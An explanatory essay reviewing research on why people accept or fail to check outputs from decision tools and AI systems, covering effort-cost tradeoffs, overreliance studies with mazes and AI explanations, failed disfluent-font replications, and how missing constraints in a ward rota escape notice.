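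If people take the easiest route, a designer can improve their decisions by making the better method the easiest one, without asking them to try harder. *Evaluating the Impact of DSS, Cognitive Effort, and Incentives on Strategy Selection* (Todd and Benbasat, 1999) examines how designers could steer users this way.

Taylor criticizes the claim that effort comes first, objecting in *Perceived Effort Saved's Influence on Perceptions of Effort and Accuracy* to how Todd and Benbasat measured quality. Todd and Benbasat asked people to choose, say, an apartment as if for themselves, then scored the choice by how closely it matched the result of weighted adding. But a person who cannot stand noise is not making a mistake by rejecting a noisy apartment, whatever its other merits. Taylor also cites a 1975 study by Wright in which people thought the conjunctive rule more likely than other methods to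 find the best option. Some of Todd and Benbasat's subjects may have used a shortcut because they believed it was both easier and better, in which case they did not think they were giving up accuracy.

Chu and Spires (2000), in *The joint effects of effort and quality on decision strategy choice*, argue that saving effort is not enough to change how people decide. In Taylor's account of their work, people trade quality against effort throughout, rather than meeting a minimum standard of quality and then choosing whatever is easiest. A model built on this idea fitted some of Todd and Benbasat's own data better than the original model did. Two older studies that Taylor describes, Bettman and Zins (1979) and Jarvenpaa (1989), found that people took longer over badly laid-out information to keep their accuracy up.

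Chu and Spires seem to have the stronger argument, because people who only wanted to minimise effort would never check anything. Checking a tool's output nearly always takes more effort than accepting it, so the disagreement is about how much extra effort people will tolerate.

In his own experiment, Taylor gave 72 business students the same decision tool but varied a pop-up message to change how much work they thought it had saved them. The more effort students thought the tool had saved, the more accurate they tended to think it was, although this explained only about 15% of the variation in perceived accuracy. If that holds elsewhere, a labour-saving tool lowers the user's estimate of p, the chance of an error, without making fewer errors.

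### Mazes with a fallible guide

None of these aids gave people a finished answer that might be wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, were apparently the first to test the cost-benefit account directly with AI advice. They were responding to earlier studies in which showing people an AI system's explanation had failed to stop them from accepting wrong answers. They suspected that the explanations had taken too much work to use. If a person has to read a passage to answer a question, and the AI's explanation is about as hard to read as the passage, the explanation saves her no effort in checking the answer.

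In five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, 731 crowd workers had to find the one reachable exit out of four in a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in a pilot study. In some conditions it also showed the path it had supposedly taken, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers varied the size of the maze, the form of the explanation and the reward, and measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

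The first study compared a bare suggestion with one whose path was highlighted on the maze. With bare suggestions, over-reliance rose as the mazes grew from 10 × 10 squares to 25 × 25. Highlighting the path made no difference in the small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest ones (50 × 50). The researchers had expected it to help in the medium mazes too, but found no clear effect there.

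In the second study, the explanation described the same path in a written list of moves (left, up, right, up and so on), so the reader had to trace it on the maze herself. Over-reliance was higher than with the highlighted path in both medium and large mazes, and an exploratory comparison found written directions no better than no explanation. The third study made errors easier to spot by colouring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to zero, but only 15 people saw this version, with about three wrong suggestions each.

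The fourth study varied the bonus for a correct answer. Each of 114 people did half the large mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer and the other half for 50 cents, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. The fifth study measured how much pay people would give up for easier checking. They chose repeatedly between doing a maze with a bare suggestion for 100 credits and doing one with an explanation for fewer credits. The software adjusted the lower offer towards the point where the two options seemed equally attractive. People gave up about 19 credits more for highlighted paths than for written ones, which was roughly two cents of the ten that a maze paid.

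Together these results are strong evidence against the idea that people follow AI advice no matter how easy it is to check. It's less certain that changes in effort explain the results. A highlighted path is quicker to check than a written one, but it also makes a crossed wall easier to see, so it lowers c and raises d at the same time. The blue path hardly needs checking. The larger mazes have a similar problem, since people may have tried to solve them, failed, and so accepted more wrong exits. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured what people accepted, and someone who checks and misses the error gives the same answer as someone who never checks. The bonus is the cleanest manipulation in the five studies because it changes neither the maze nor the explanation.

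The ambiguity matters less for tool designers, because a display that makes errors both quicker to find and harder to miss is better on either reading. But a maze is an unusually favourable case. The highlighted path shows accurately and in full what the simulated AI did, and it either crosses a wall or doesn't. A similar display on the ward manager's rota would not reveal the problem with Thursday night, because the software's model doesn't include the constraint that the rota breaks.

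### Retrieved passages and AI explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of checking text that an AI system has extracted from a document. They gave 162 members of the public answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had deliberately made about 30% of the answers false but plausible.

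One group of 54 could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a standard search method picked out as sharing the most wording with the answer. The third read an explanation written by an AI model. The table gives the group averages. Irons and colleagues report the times and acceptance rates, and the last two columns are estimates calculated from their figures for acceptance and overall accuracy.

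| Support | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 64.7% | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | about 40% | about 2% |

People checked answers faster with explanations or retrieved passages than with the full article, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. However, the groups differed greatly in the kind of mistake they made. Over ten answers, people reading explanations saved about three and a half minutes compared with people reading the article, but accepted roughly one more wrong answer. People reading the retrieved passages saved about two minutes and accepted no more wrong answers than the article readers.

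People in the explanation group did not notice that their checks were worse. Their average confidence was 4.2 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for people with the full article, and they trusted the AI that produced the answers more than either of the other groups did. Like the ward manager who relied on a glance, they thought a quick check found far more than it did.

The participants had some reason to check less carefully, though, because the researchers had told them that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct and explain its assessment. In fact, the researchers had prompted the model to justify whatever answer it was given, and it only sometimes flagged a false one. A model prompted to argue both sides might well have done less harm, and Irons and colleagues suggest testing this.

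People who saw the passages also rejected about one right answer in six, which p × d × L leaves out. That may be acceptable when 30% of answers are wrong. If only 5% were wrong and people behaved the same way, they would catch four errors in every 100 answers and reject 15 correct ones. People might reject fewer answers, though, if they saw fewer wrong ones. A fuller version of the rule would subtract the harm from rejecting correct answers, and the subtraction would be largest for the most reliable tools.

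The form of support made no significant difference to accuracy for short facts, such as the location of a study, but for lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than those with an AI explanation. A summary can be wrong because it omits something, and a reader who has only a short explanation may have nothing to compare the summary with. Irons and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but it is worth following up because a rota or a route is much more like a summary than a single fact.

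Before the analysis, Irons and colleagues removed articles on which people had barely opened the supporting material, and replaced participants who did this repeatedly. This makes sense for comparing kinds of support, but it means the results only describe what happens after people decide to check. In ordinary use, many would never open the supporting material, and the kind that takes the least effort to use might then do better than it did in the study because more people would look at it.

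*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) is a review covering systems such as an airline's chatbot or a hospital's medical assistant. It concludes that citing sources tends to reduce reliance on wrong answers because sources make checking easier, whereas explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. An explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

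The maze studies, where explanations did help, used a kind of explanation that users could check more easily. Someone who sees a highlighted path can compare it with the walls on the screen, which the AI did not draw. A fluent paragraph defending an answer gives the user nothing to compare it with unless she goes back to the source. A retrieved passage makes checking easier because it gives her something independent to check against, which a justification usually does not.

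Blanchard and colleagues also found that researchers seldom observe checking itself. All 18 studies in their main table examine whether people relied on the AI, but only six examine whether they verified its answer, and only two whether they were sceptical of it in the first place. In most of this literature, then, researchers infer less checking from greater acceptance.

*Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) reports a survey that asked 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria whether they verified what AI told them. Many had trouble with slow connections, old devices or expensive mobile data, which add practical difficulty or expense to the mental effort of checking. Of those who had received unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified what the AI told them, compared with 80.8% of the others. Trouble with connections and data had little or no association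 with verifying.

The survey is weak evidence against the effort account, which the bonus experiment supports. Its figures suggest that p affected these users' checking and c did not, but they are self-reports, and people who say they verify may do so rarely. People who have to ration their internet data may also save AI for questions that matter, which would raise L along with c and hide c's effect on checking. The survey cannot rule out either possibility.

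### Do people weigh costs, or only behave as if they did?

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is at least partly a "strategic choice", although they describe people as weighing the costs and benefits subconsciously. Todd and Benbasat's "as if" wording is more cautious. The difference matters because people who actually weigh the costs and benefits of a check should respond to better figures for p and d, but people who follow a habit that tends to save effort may not.

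Nobody in these studies can have done the full calculation. It needs four numbers, the user doesn't have at least two of them, and finding those could easily take longer than the check. Simon made the same objection to the economists of the 1950s, and it applies just as well to decisions about checking.

The maze workers earned $4 for about 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. One suggestion in five was wrong and the bonus was one cent, so even a perfect check was worth a fifth of a cent, or about half a second of their time. The first study offered no bonus. Workers motivated only by money would not have checked anything, yet highlighted paths still reduced over-reliance. People evidently cared about being right, or enjoyed the mazes, as a few of them said.

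Habit does not explain the results either, because people in the bonus study changed their behaviour within a single session when the reward changed. They received no feedback during the session on which answers were correct, so they cannot have learned from their mistakes that the better-paid mazes deserved more care, and must have responded to the reward itself.

People probably check less when checking takes more effort and more when the stakes are higher, but they judge both by feel, which may be a poor guide to how large either is. In the experiment by Bettman and colleagues, the effort people reported was only loosely related to the time they spent, so a quick check can feel like a lot of work. A proper test of the calculation would have to show that people stop checking near the point where p × d × L equals c, or that doubling p changes their behaviour as much as doubling L does, and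 none of these experiments showed either.

The rule also does not describe checks that people miss because they never think of them, since a person can only weigh a check they have thought of. The pilots who never zoomed in on DPR probably did not think of doing so. Making the night shifts easier to check, or paying the ward manager more to get the rota right, will help only if it leads her to think of the rule about senior nurses.

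## Why a finished look is taken for correctness

People seldom think to check an output when nothing about it bothers them. The ward manager's rota has a name in every cell, hours that add up and no red warnings. A report from an AI model has fluent sentences, tidy headings and a list of references. Some tools also give exact figures, such as a fairness score of 94.3%, or add an explanation or a chart. Users can easily take these features as signs of quality, but software can produce all of them even when the answer is wrong.

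Information that is easy to take in, or an answer that is easy to reach, can feel correct. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency, and they use it to explain part of why people take a finished look for correctness. A simpler explanation is that people have learned from experience that work that looks careful usually is. Experiments support only part of the fluency explanation, and the habit of trusting work that looks careful works well with some tools and badly with others.

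### The feeling of rightness

Suppose a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. Simple addition would reveal the mistake, but people who feel sure of their first answer see no reason to check it.

In *Meta-Reasoning*, a review of research on how people monitor their own thinking, Ackerman and Thompson (2017) use the term "feeling of rightness" for the degree to which the first solution that comes to mind feels right. People think further when this feeling is weak and stop when it is strong.

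Researchers study the feeling by asking people to answer the same problem twice. Each person gives the first answer that comes to mind, often under a deadline, rates how right it feels, and then reconsiders it. People who give a high rating spend little time reconsidering and rarely change their answer, compared with those who give a low one.

Answers that come to mind quickly feel right whether or not they are, so this feeling is an unreliable guide to how much effort an answer needs. Much of the evidence linking speed to the feeling is correlational, but some researchers have varied the delay between a problem and a proposed solution, and Ackerman and Thompson take the results as evidence that speed itself affects how sure people are. Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, tested whether the feeling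 depends instead on how quickly people can enter an answer. They varied the entry time in two experiments and found no effect on the feeling.

People also lower their standards the longer they work on a problem. When researchers ask for a confidence rating every few seconds, people at first answer only if they are fairly sure, but later they settle for less. Some eventually give answers they are only 20% confident in, even when they could say "I don't know". They lower the confidence they require much as Simon's house seller lowers the acceptable price. If the same happens during a check, a manager who gets stuck halfway through a rota may approve something she would have questioned at the start.

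The theory was developed for answers people come up with themselves, but the manager did not come up with the rota. The delay experiments, in which somebody else supplied the solution, are the closest laboratory case. A tool's answer may also feel right because it matches something the user already had in mind. That may be why one pilot on the Portland flight accepted the computer's whole route when he had decided only to go north.

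A neat layout could have a similar effect. If information that is easy to read also feels right, a clear grid might be enough to make a bad rota seem safe.

### The experiments with hard-to-read type

In 2007, Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre published evidence that seemed to support this idea. They gave 40 Princeton students three problems of the bat-and-ball kind. Half the students read them in normal type and half in type that was hard to read. Those given the hard type solved 2.45 on average, compared with 1.90 for the others. The researchers proposed that these students mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problems, and so thought harder.

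Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, counted more than 133 academic articles and at least three bestselling books that cited the finding. They then pooled the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment, for a total of 7,367 people. The average score was 1.43 with normal type and 1.42 with hard-to-read type. Given the margin of error, hard-to-read type could add at most about one correct answer for every 20 people. Of the 17 experiments, only the original found significantly higher scores with hard-to-read type.

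Meyer and colleagues also traced the original result to one of the three problems, which asks how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. Sixteen of the 20 students with hard-to-read type solved it, but four of the 20 with normal type did. The two groups did about equally well on the other two problems. Half of a separate sample of 300 Princeton students solved the widget problem, so the students with normal type had probably just done unusually badly.

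Alter and colleagues responded to failed replications by suggesting that hard-to-read type helps only people able enough to benefit from extra thought. *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues* (2013), by Thompson and colleagues, had found signs of this and concluded that accuracy might improve only for "the most cognitively able". But Meyer and colleagues, who by then included Thompson and Ackerman, found no benefit among Yale students. They also looked at 2,145 people who could solve all three problems after a hint that the tempting answers were wrong. Before the hint, these people averaged 2.46 correct answers with normal type and 2.45 with hard-to-read type.

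Other tasks gave similar results. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated another experiment from the 2007 paper, in which people judged whether a conclusion follows from its premises. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the benefit of hard-to-read type as 0.64 standard deviations in the original and −0.03 in the replication, which is indistinguishable from zero. *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2020) found no benefit, whether or not people were good with numbers.

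There are a few exceptions. Meyer and colleagues mention that two of them reproduced an effect of hard-to-read type on football bets, but it was tiny and disappeared when they reworded the question. Korn, Ries and colleagues (2017), in *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample*, report mixed results on whether such type makes people less sensitive to how a choice is worded. These exceptions are too small and too dependent on the task to support the general claim.

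Hard-to-read type slows people down slightly. Across four of the experiments that Meyer and colleagues pooled, the average time rose from 50 to 53 seconds. Thompson, Ackerman and colleagues (2013), in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency*, found that people spent the extra time thinking rather than reading, but did not change their answers more often. They speculate that most people used that time to justify the answer they already had.

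Thompson and colleagues also distinguish answer fluency, which is how easily an answer comes to mind, from perceptual fluency, which is how easily a person can read the problem. Alter and colleagues objected that perceptual fluency contributes to answer fluency. However, people in Thompson's experiments produced their first answers just as quickly when the type was hard to read, and those answers felt just as right. Answer fluency did affect how right an answer felt, and the effect was equal in both kinds of type.

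These results make it unlikely that the manager trusts her rota because the grid is easy to read, and they give designers no reason to expect that an ugly typeface would make her check it. But the experiments changed how a question looked, and no participant judged another person's work. A manager who sees overlapping text and missing names on a rota has a reason to doubt it beyond the effort of reading it, because in her experience such flaws come with mistakes.

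### When a good look is evidence

A good look is evidence of quality if correct outputs have it more often than wrong ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a fine-looking output is wrong:

P(wrong | looks fine) = P(looks fine | wrong) × P(wrong) ÷ P(looks fine)

Suppose an older tool and a newer one each get 10% of their outputs wrong, and 95% of each tool's correct outputs look fine. Most of the older tool's mistakes leave visible traces, such as an empty shift, so only 30% of its wrong outputs look fine, compared with 90% of the newer tool's. The table shows the results for 1,000 outputs from each tool.

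| | Older tool | Newer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs that look fine | 855 | 855 |
| Wrong outputs that look fine | 30 | 90 |
| Chance that a fine-looking output is wrong | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| Chance that a bad-looking output is wrong | 61% | 18% |

With the older tool, 10% of all outputs are wrong, compared with 3.4% of those that look fine. With the newer tool, an output that looks fine is almost as likely to be wrong as any other output, and it would be just as likely if 95% of wrong outputs looked fine. A glance misses the wrong outputs that look fine, so a user who overestimates how well appearance indicates correctness also overestimates how many errors she can catch at a glance.

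The difference is large enough to change which checks are worth making. On the ward, a bad rota cost £2,000, and a full check cost £60 and caught 80% of bad ones. If the check catches good-looking errors as often as any others, it saves an average of about £54 on a fine-looking rota from the older tool, which is less than the check costs, and about £152 on one from the newer tool. A manager who used the older tool was therefore sensible to get into the habit of approving anything that looked fine. Keeping that habit after the switch would cost the ward an average of about £92 for each fine-looking rota, the £152 saving minus the £60 check.

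Upgrading to a more accurate tool may not solve the problem. Suppose the newer tool makes half as many errors, so that 5% of its outputs are wrong, but 90% of the wrong ones look fine. A fine-looking output is then wrong 4.7% of the time, more often than with the older tool. The error rate would have to fall to about 3.6% before a fine-looking output was as reliable as one from the older tool.

The manager would have trouble noticing any of this. Suppose both tools are wrong 10% of the time, as in the table. The older one produces 115 bad-looking outputs in 1,000 and the newer one 55, so the newer tool seems better although it makes just as many mistakes.

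These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain because someone must first find the errors that don't show. But there is good reason to think many tools resemble the newer one. For example, scheduling software that enforces every rule in its model will not display a broken rule, so its remaining errors involve things the display leaves out.

Polished text used to suggest quality because somebody who could produce a well-organised review of 50 papers had usually read them. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, point out that AI models can now produce fluent, structured text with citations, so readers can no longer easily tell whether a researcher has verified a synthesis. Readers who learned to judge reviews before these models existed may still rely on polish as a sign of quality.

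### Charts and tables that seem to confirm the answer

A chart or table next to an answer seems to offer more than polish, because the user can inspect it. *A Preliminary Roadmap for LLMs as Assistants* (2024) reports interviews with people who work with knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things, such as a film and its director. Of 20 interviewees, 11 wanted an AI assistant to justify its answers with visualisations. Their most common reason was "to increase trust in the LLM", the language model behind the assistant.

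Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) built a tool of this kind, LinkQ, and watched 14 practitioners use it (*The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*). The user types a question, a language model turns it into a database query, and the tool displays the query as a diagram, with a table of the items in the query. In an earlier test on 120 questions, LinkQ was right between 54% and 92% of the time, depending on the type of question. The researchers deliberately included some questions that LinkQ tended to get wrong.

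Li and colleagues told participants that LinkQ would make mistakes, demonstrated an unexpected result and put caution icons next to the text that the model generated. Even so, people often trusted wrong answers, and some invented circumstances that would make a wrong answer right. Four of the 14 participants took answers at face value, including one who said, "I don't really know whether it's right or not, but it says it is."

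Experts on knowledge graphs made a different mistake. They studied the diagram of the query and generally believed the answer if the diagram matched their own idea of how to query the database. One was certain that the answer would be correct before he had run the query. Checking the diagram did provide some evidence, since a badly built query can give a wrong answer. But a query with a sensible structure can still refer to the wrong item, or the database may lack the relevant fact.

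This fits the idea that an answer feels right when it matches what a person already had in mind. Like the failed type experiments, it also suggests that attractiveness matters little. Nobody chose the most decorative display, a graph of the results, as their main view, and everybody read the results in a table.

Another of Li and colleagues' findings is harder to explain this way. The display that participants liked best, and that most increased their trust in the model, was a diagram showing which stage of the process LinkQ had reached. Several said it helped them understand what was going on, and it may well have. But LinkQ goes through the same stages when its answer is wrong, so watching them provides hardly any evidence about whether a particular answer is correct.

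Li and colleagues blame the over-trust on the helpful-looking visualisations, but their study could not establish this because every participant who used LinkQ had the visualisations. People might have trusted a bare answer just as much. Many participants also made an effort to check answers. Seven followed links to the sources, and five tested answers against related facts in the database. The study is best read as a close description of how checks go wrong among people who know they should check.

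A smaller study found similar behaviour with plain tables. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) asked five graduate students in food science and computer science to verify a chatbot's answers about food and disease. A table beside the chat listed the relationships the chatbot had retrieved, such as a food containing a chemical. The researchers had tampered with the system, for instance by reversing the meaning of positive and negative correlations in the chatbot's instructions, so the chatbot could describe a harmful chemical as beneficial. They told the students only that the answers might contain errors.

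The students tended to read the answer first and then search the table for entries that agreed with it. One stopped after checking "a couple of strings of information" because the answer "looked right". Another skipped the check when an answer matched her expectations, and a third accepted answers that "looked generic enough". Students often searched for matching words instead of following the chain from food to chemical to disease, especially when the answer was long. Such a search will usually find matches even when the answer is wrong, because the chatbot wrote its answer from the same retrieved material.

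The software had sorted the rows by type of relationship for readability, but some students also took the order as a sign of relevance. They assumed that items appearing several times were more important, although repetition did not indicate importance. The study had only five participants, one analyst and no comparison group, so it cannot show how common these mistakes are, but it does show that some people mistook formatting for a sign of quality.

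The students' trouble with long answers raises the question of whether length alone makes people more confident. Neither study varied only the length of an explanation or only the exactness of its figures. The closest evidence comes from Irons and colleagues, who found misplaced confidence in people who read AI explanations, but they compared explanations with sources, not long explanations with short ones.

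### Finished documents and fewer questions

The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) uses a much larger sample. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, used software to look for 11 kinds of behaviour in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of these, Claude produced an artifact, such as code, a document or an interactive tool. The table compares these conversations with the other 8,621.

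| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |

Users who received artifacts put more work into the request and questioned the result less. Anthropic suggests that people may treat work as finished if it looks finished. Its other explanations are that artifacts may involve tasks where factual precision matters less, such as designing a web page, and that users may check artifacts outside the chat, where Anthropic cannot see them do so.

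That last possibility is a serious problem for the comparison. The natural way to check a program is to run it, and a user who runs it elsewhere, finds that it works and never mentions it is counted as not checking. Even the increase in refinement could involve checking, since people who ask for a change have usually looked at the work and found something they don't like.

But refinement also makes the drop in questioning more surprising. Over the whole sample, conversations in which users refined the work were 5.6 times as likely to include questions about Claude's reasoning as those without refinement. Conversations with artifacts had more refinement but fewer such questions. Perhaps users of artifacts mostly refine what they can see, such as the layout or a missing button, but this is only a guess because Anthropic's figures don't distinguish between kinds of refinement.

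The sample also includes only conversations with several exchanges, so it leaves out the people of most interest here, those who took Claude's first document and left. Because the findings are correlational, they cannot separate the effect of polish from the effect of the task. A proper test would give people the same wrong content in finished and unfinished form, which is impossible with past conversations.

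Islam and colleagues' tool, CoSLR, helps researchers carry out systematic literature reviews, from drafting research questions to writing the report. It stops at certain points until the user approves its work. After about 15 minutes using it, 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". On a scale from 1 to 5, 22 people gave a 4 or 5, 22 gave a 3, and 19 gave a 1 or 2.

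Islam and colleagues interpret a rating of 4 or 5 as willingness to accept the text unchecked. On that reading, about a third of the users would approve a report at the final checkpoint without verifying it. They suggest that people feel less need to check output that is fluent, confident and well structured. However, every participant used the same polished system, so the study cannot show that polish produced the trust.

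People who trusted the tool more tended to expect it to save more time (a correlation of 0.30). None of them had completed a review with it, so both ratings may partly reflect their general attitude to AI. What people say after 15 minutes may also differ from what they do when their own name goes on the report. The study did not measure how often the summaries were wrong, so we cannot judge from it whether the 22 people who trusted them were complacent.

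## How missing constraints escape notice

A user who checks a tidy rota can still miss what is wrong with it. Suppose the ward manager reads the whole grid, name by name. The newly qualified nurse is available on Thursday night and within her hours, and her named senior is available on days. Each entry is fine by itself. The rota is unsafe only because it breaks a rule about pairing the two nurses, and the screen doesn't show that rule.

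The manager can find most mistakes by comparing two things she can see. An empty shift conflicts with the minimum staffing level, and a nurse on duty during her holiday conflicts with the leave calendar. When a constraint is hidden, the manager has nothing to compare the rota with, so she has to remember the rule unprompted before she can see that the rota breaks it.

### Comparing and remembering

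Software can clearly show when a rule is broken, provided someone has entered the rule. In *Towards a Characterization of Scheduling Task Complexity*, Karasinski, Bresina and colleagues studied this kind of software for NASA, which expects astronauts on long missions to plan more of their own time. They asked 31 people to build or repair a crew timeline in a program called Playbook. Some activities had to happen at certain hours or before another activity. Others needed a resource such as a communications link, or equipment that only one person could use at a time, such as a treadmill. Playbook outlined an activity in red if its placement broke one of these rules.

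A Playbook user doesn't have to remember that two activities need the same treadmill, because a red outline shows the clash. People still generally took longer and left more violations when more activities had constraints, but they could see where the violations were.

The ward's rule about senior nurses would be easy to include in a program like this. Like the rule about the communications link, it allows one thing to go ahead only if another is available. Without the rule, the tool doesn't outline Thursday night in red, and a manager who has seen it flag every other kind of clash may well conclude that the rota breaks no rules.

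A careful check can be worth less when a mistake comes from a missing rule. On the ward, a bad rota costs £2,000 and one in 20 is bad, so a £60 check has to catch at least 60% of bad rotas to pay for itself. The manager's chance of catching a visible mistake depends mostly on how carefully she reads. When a rule is missing, she has to think of the rule and then spot the breach, so the two chances multiply. If she thinks of the rule half the time and then spots 95% of breaches, she catches 47.5%, and the £60 check saves an average of £47.50.

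Reading more carefully could raise the 95% slightly, but it helps little in the half of cases where the rule never comes to mind. Names on the page may remind her of the rule, but only by chance. Since scheduling software leaves few visible mistakes, most of the mistakes left for a person to find are the kind that careful reading is least likely to catch.

### Three checks on the same rota

The manager could check the rota against the tool's own list of rules, against last week's rota, or against a list of requirements that she writes before looking at the rota. Some of these checks could not reveal the missing senior nurse, however carefully she did them.

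The software built the rota to satisfy the four rules on its list, so a manager who checks the rota against that list mostly repeats the software's work. She might find a programming fault or a wrong leave date, but she won't find Thursday's problem however long she checks, because no rule on the list covers it. The pilots on the Cheyenne flight were in the same position when they compared routes using the forecast that the computer had treated as certain.

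She could instead put the rota aside and ask what the four rules leave out. That might work, but she would be trying to remember missing rules rather than checking the rota against the list.

Last week's rota can also contain rules that nobody wrote down. Suppose the senior nurse likes nights and has worked them every week until now. The two names have always appeared together, so the ward has followed its rule by accident. This week the senior nurse is on days, and comparing the two rotas would show the change.

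The manager might still miss the change when comparing the rota with last week's. Twenty nurses over seven days make 140 cells, and on a ward with rotating shifts a large share of them change every week, so the one change that matters looks like all the others. The comparison also fails if the newly qualified nurse had no nights last week, or if last week's rota broke the rule too and nobody noticed.

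Past experience is a poor guide to requirements it has not tested. In his 1962 work on people who live on flood plains, quoted in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), Robert Kates found that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that managers thought worth worrying about. He wrote of an inability to imagine floods that had never occurred. Staff on a ward that has never had an emergency on an unsupervised night have the same difficulty imagining one.

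In the third check, the manager starts with the ward's needs instead of the rota. Before opening the software, she writes down who is away this week, who is new, and who must work with whom. If she writes "new nurses with their seniors on nights", she can then check that requirement quickly by reading the seven night shifts.

This is the only one of the three checks designed to bring up a rule that neither the software nor an earlier rota contains. But if she does not remember the rule while writing her list, she will check the rota against an incomplete list, and she may feel more confident afterwards because she wrote it herself. If she reuses the list, it can also go out of date, as the software's did.

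The argument for writing the list first assumes that people find it harder to think of missing items when they are looking at an incomplete list. Psychologists used cars to test a similar assumption in the 1970s.

### The car that would not start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches and sub-branches. Engineers use them to judge the safety of technologies too new to have useful failure statistics, such as nuclear reactors in the 1970s. Whoever draws the tree has to decide which branches to include. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein varied the structure of a tree for a car that does not start to see how this affected people's estimates.

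Slovic and his co-authors describe the main experiment in the 1980 chapter. The full tree had six named branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh was labelled "all other problems". One group of college students saw this tree. A second saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a third saw it without the battery, fuel and other engine branches.

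The students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused. They read in the instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", which was why there was a category for everything else.

Removing branches from the diagram does not change how reliable cars are, so students in the second group should have moved the missing branches' whole share into "all other problems". That category accounted for 7.8% of delays in the full tree. Adding the shares of the three missing branches should have raised it sixfold, to 46.8%, but according to Slovic and colleagues, it only doubled. The table shows these results per 100 delays. The figures in the last column are approximate because they are calculated from the doubling.

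| Cause of delay | Full tree | Pruned tree, if people had allowed for what was missing | Pruned tree, what people estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, fuel and other engine problems | 53 | 53 | about 84 |
| Starting, ignition and mischief | 39 | not shown | not shown |
| All other problems | 8 | 47 | about 16 |

Slovic and colleagues write that what was out of sight was "effectively out of mind". People put only about a fifth of the 39 missing delays in the category meant for them. They assigned the rest to the branches still on the page, blaming the battery, the fuel system and the engine for delays that the full-tree group had attributed to other causes.

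A second study had the same result, along with a finding that matters more for checking. People who saw a pruned tree, which listed fewer causes of failure, also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start for any reason.

If the same thing happens on the ward, the tool's short list of rules fails to remind the manager of the rule about seniors and also makes a bad rota seem less likely to her. She can think of only four ways for a rota to be bad, and the software has dealt with all of them, so she has less reason to look for a fifth. In the rule for when a check is worth making, an incomplete list lowers both d, the chance of finding the error, and her estimate of p, the chance that there is one.

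The students may not have known much about cars, so Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein repeated the experiment with professional mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average. The mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. They must have known that starter motors and ignition systems fail, since repairing them was part of their job, but they used too little of that knowledge when the diagram did not remind them of it. The ward manager with her rule about seniors is in much the same position.

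The experiment is an imperfect match for checking a rota. It measured how much people attributed to unnamed causes, and somebody might write a low number under "all other problems" but still think of the starter motor if asked to list what was missing. A mechanic with a real car would also have clues that the diagram did not provide, such as the click of a starter that does not turn, while the manager gets no such clue until Thursday night.

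### Why the missing share went astray

Forgetting is only one possible explanation for the manager's mistake. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) set out to test three: availability, ambiguity and credibility. They varied how believable the story behind the fault tree was, and separately recorded which causes of a fault people came up with.

Availability is the tendency to judge something as likely or common when examples of it come easily to mind. Without an ignition branch, few people think of ignition faults, so they underestimate how likely those faults are. On this account, the manager approves the rota because the rule about seniors never occurs to her, and a reminder would stop her.

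According to the ambiguity account, people do think of the missing causes but put them under other branches. The boundaries between branches are vague, so someone who sees no ignition branch might reasonably put a faulty spark plug under "other engine problems", which the second group could still see. This could explain some of the movement in the table, but not easily all of it, because vandalism does not belong under battery, fuel or engine.

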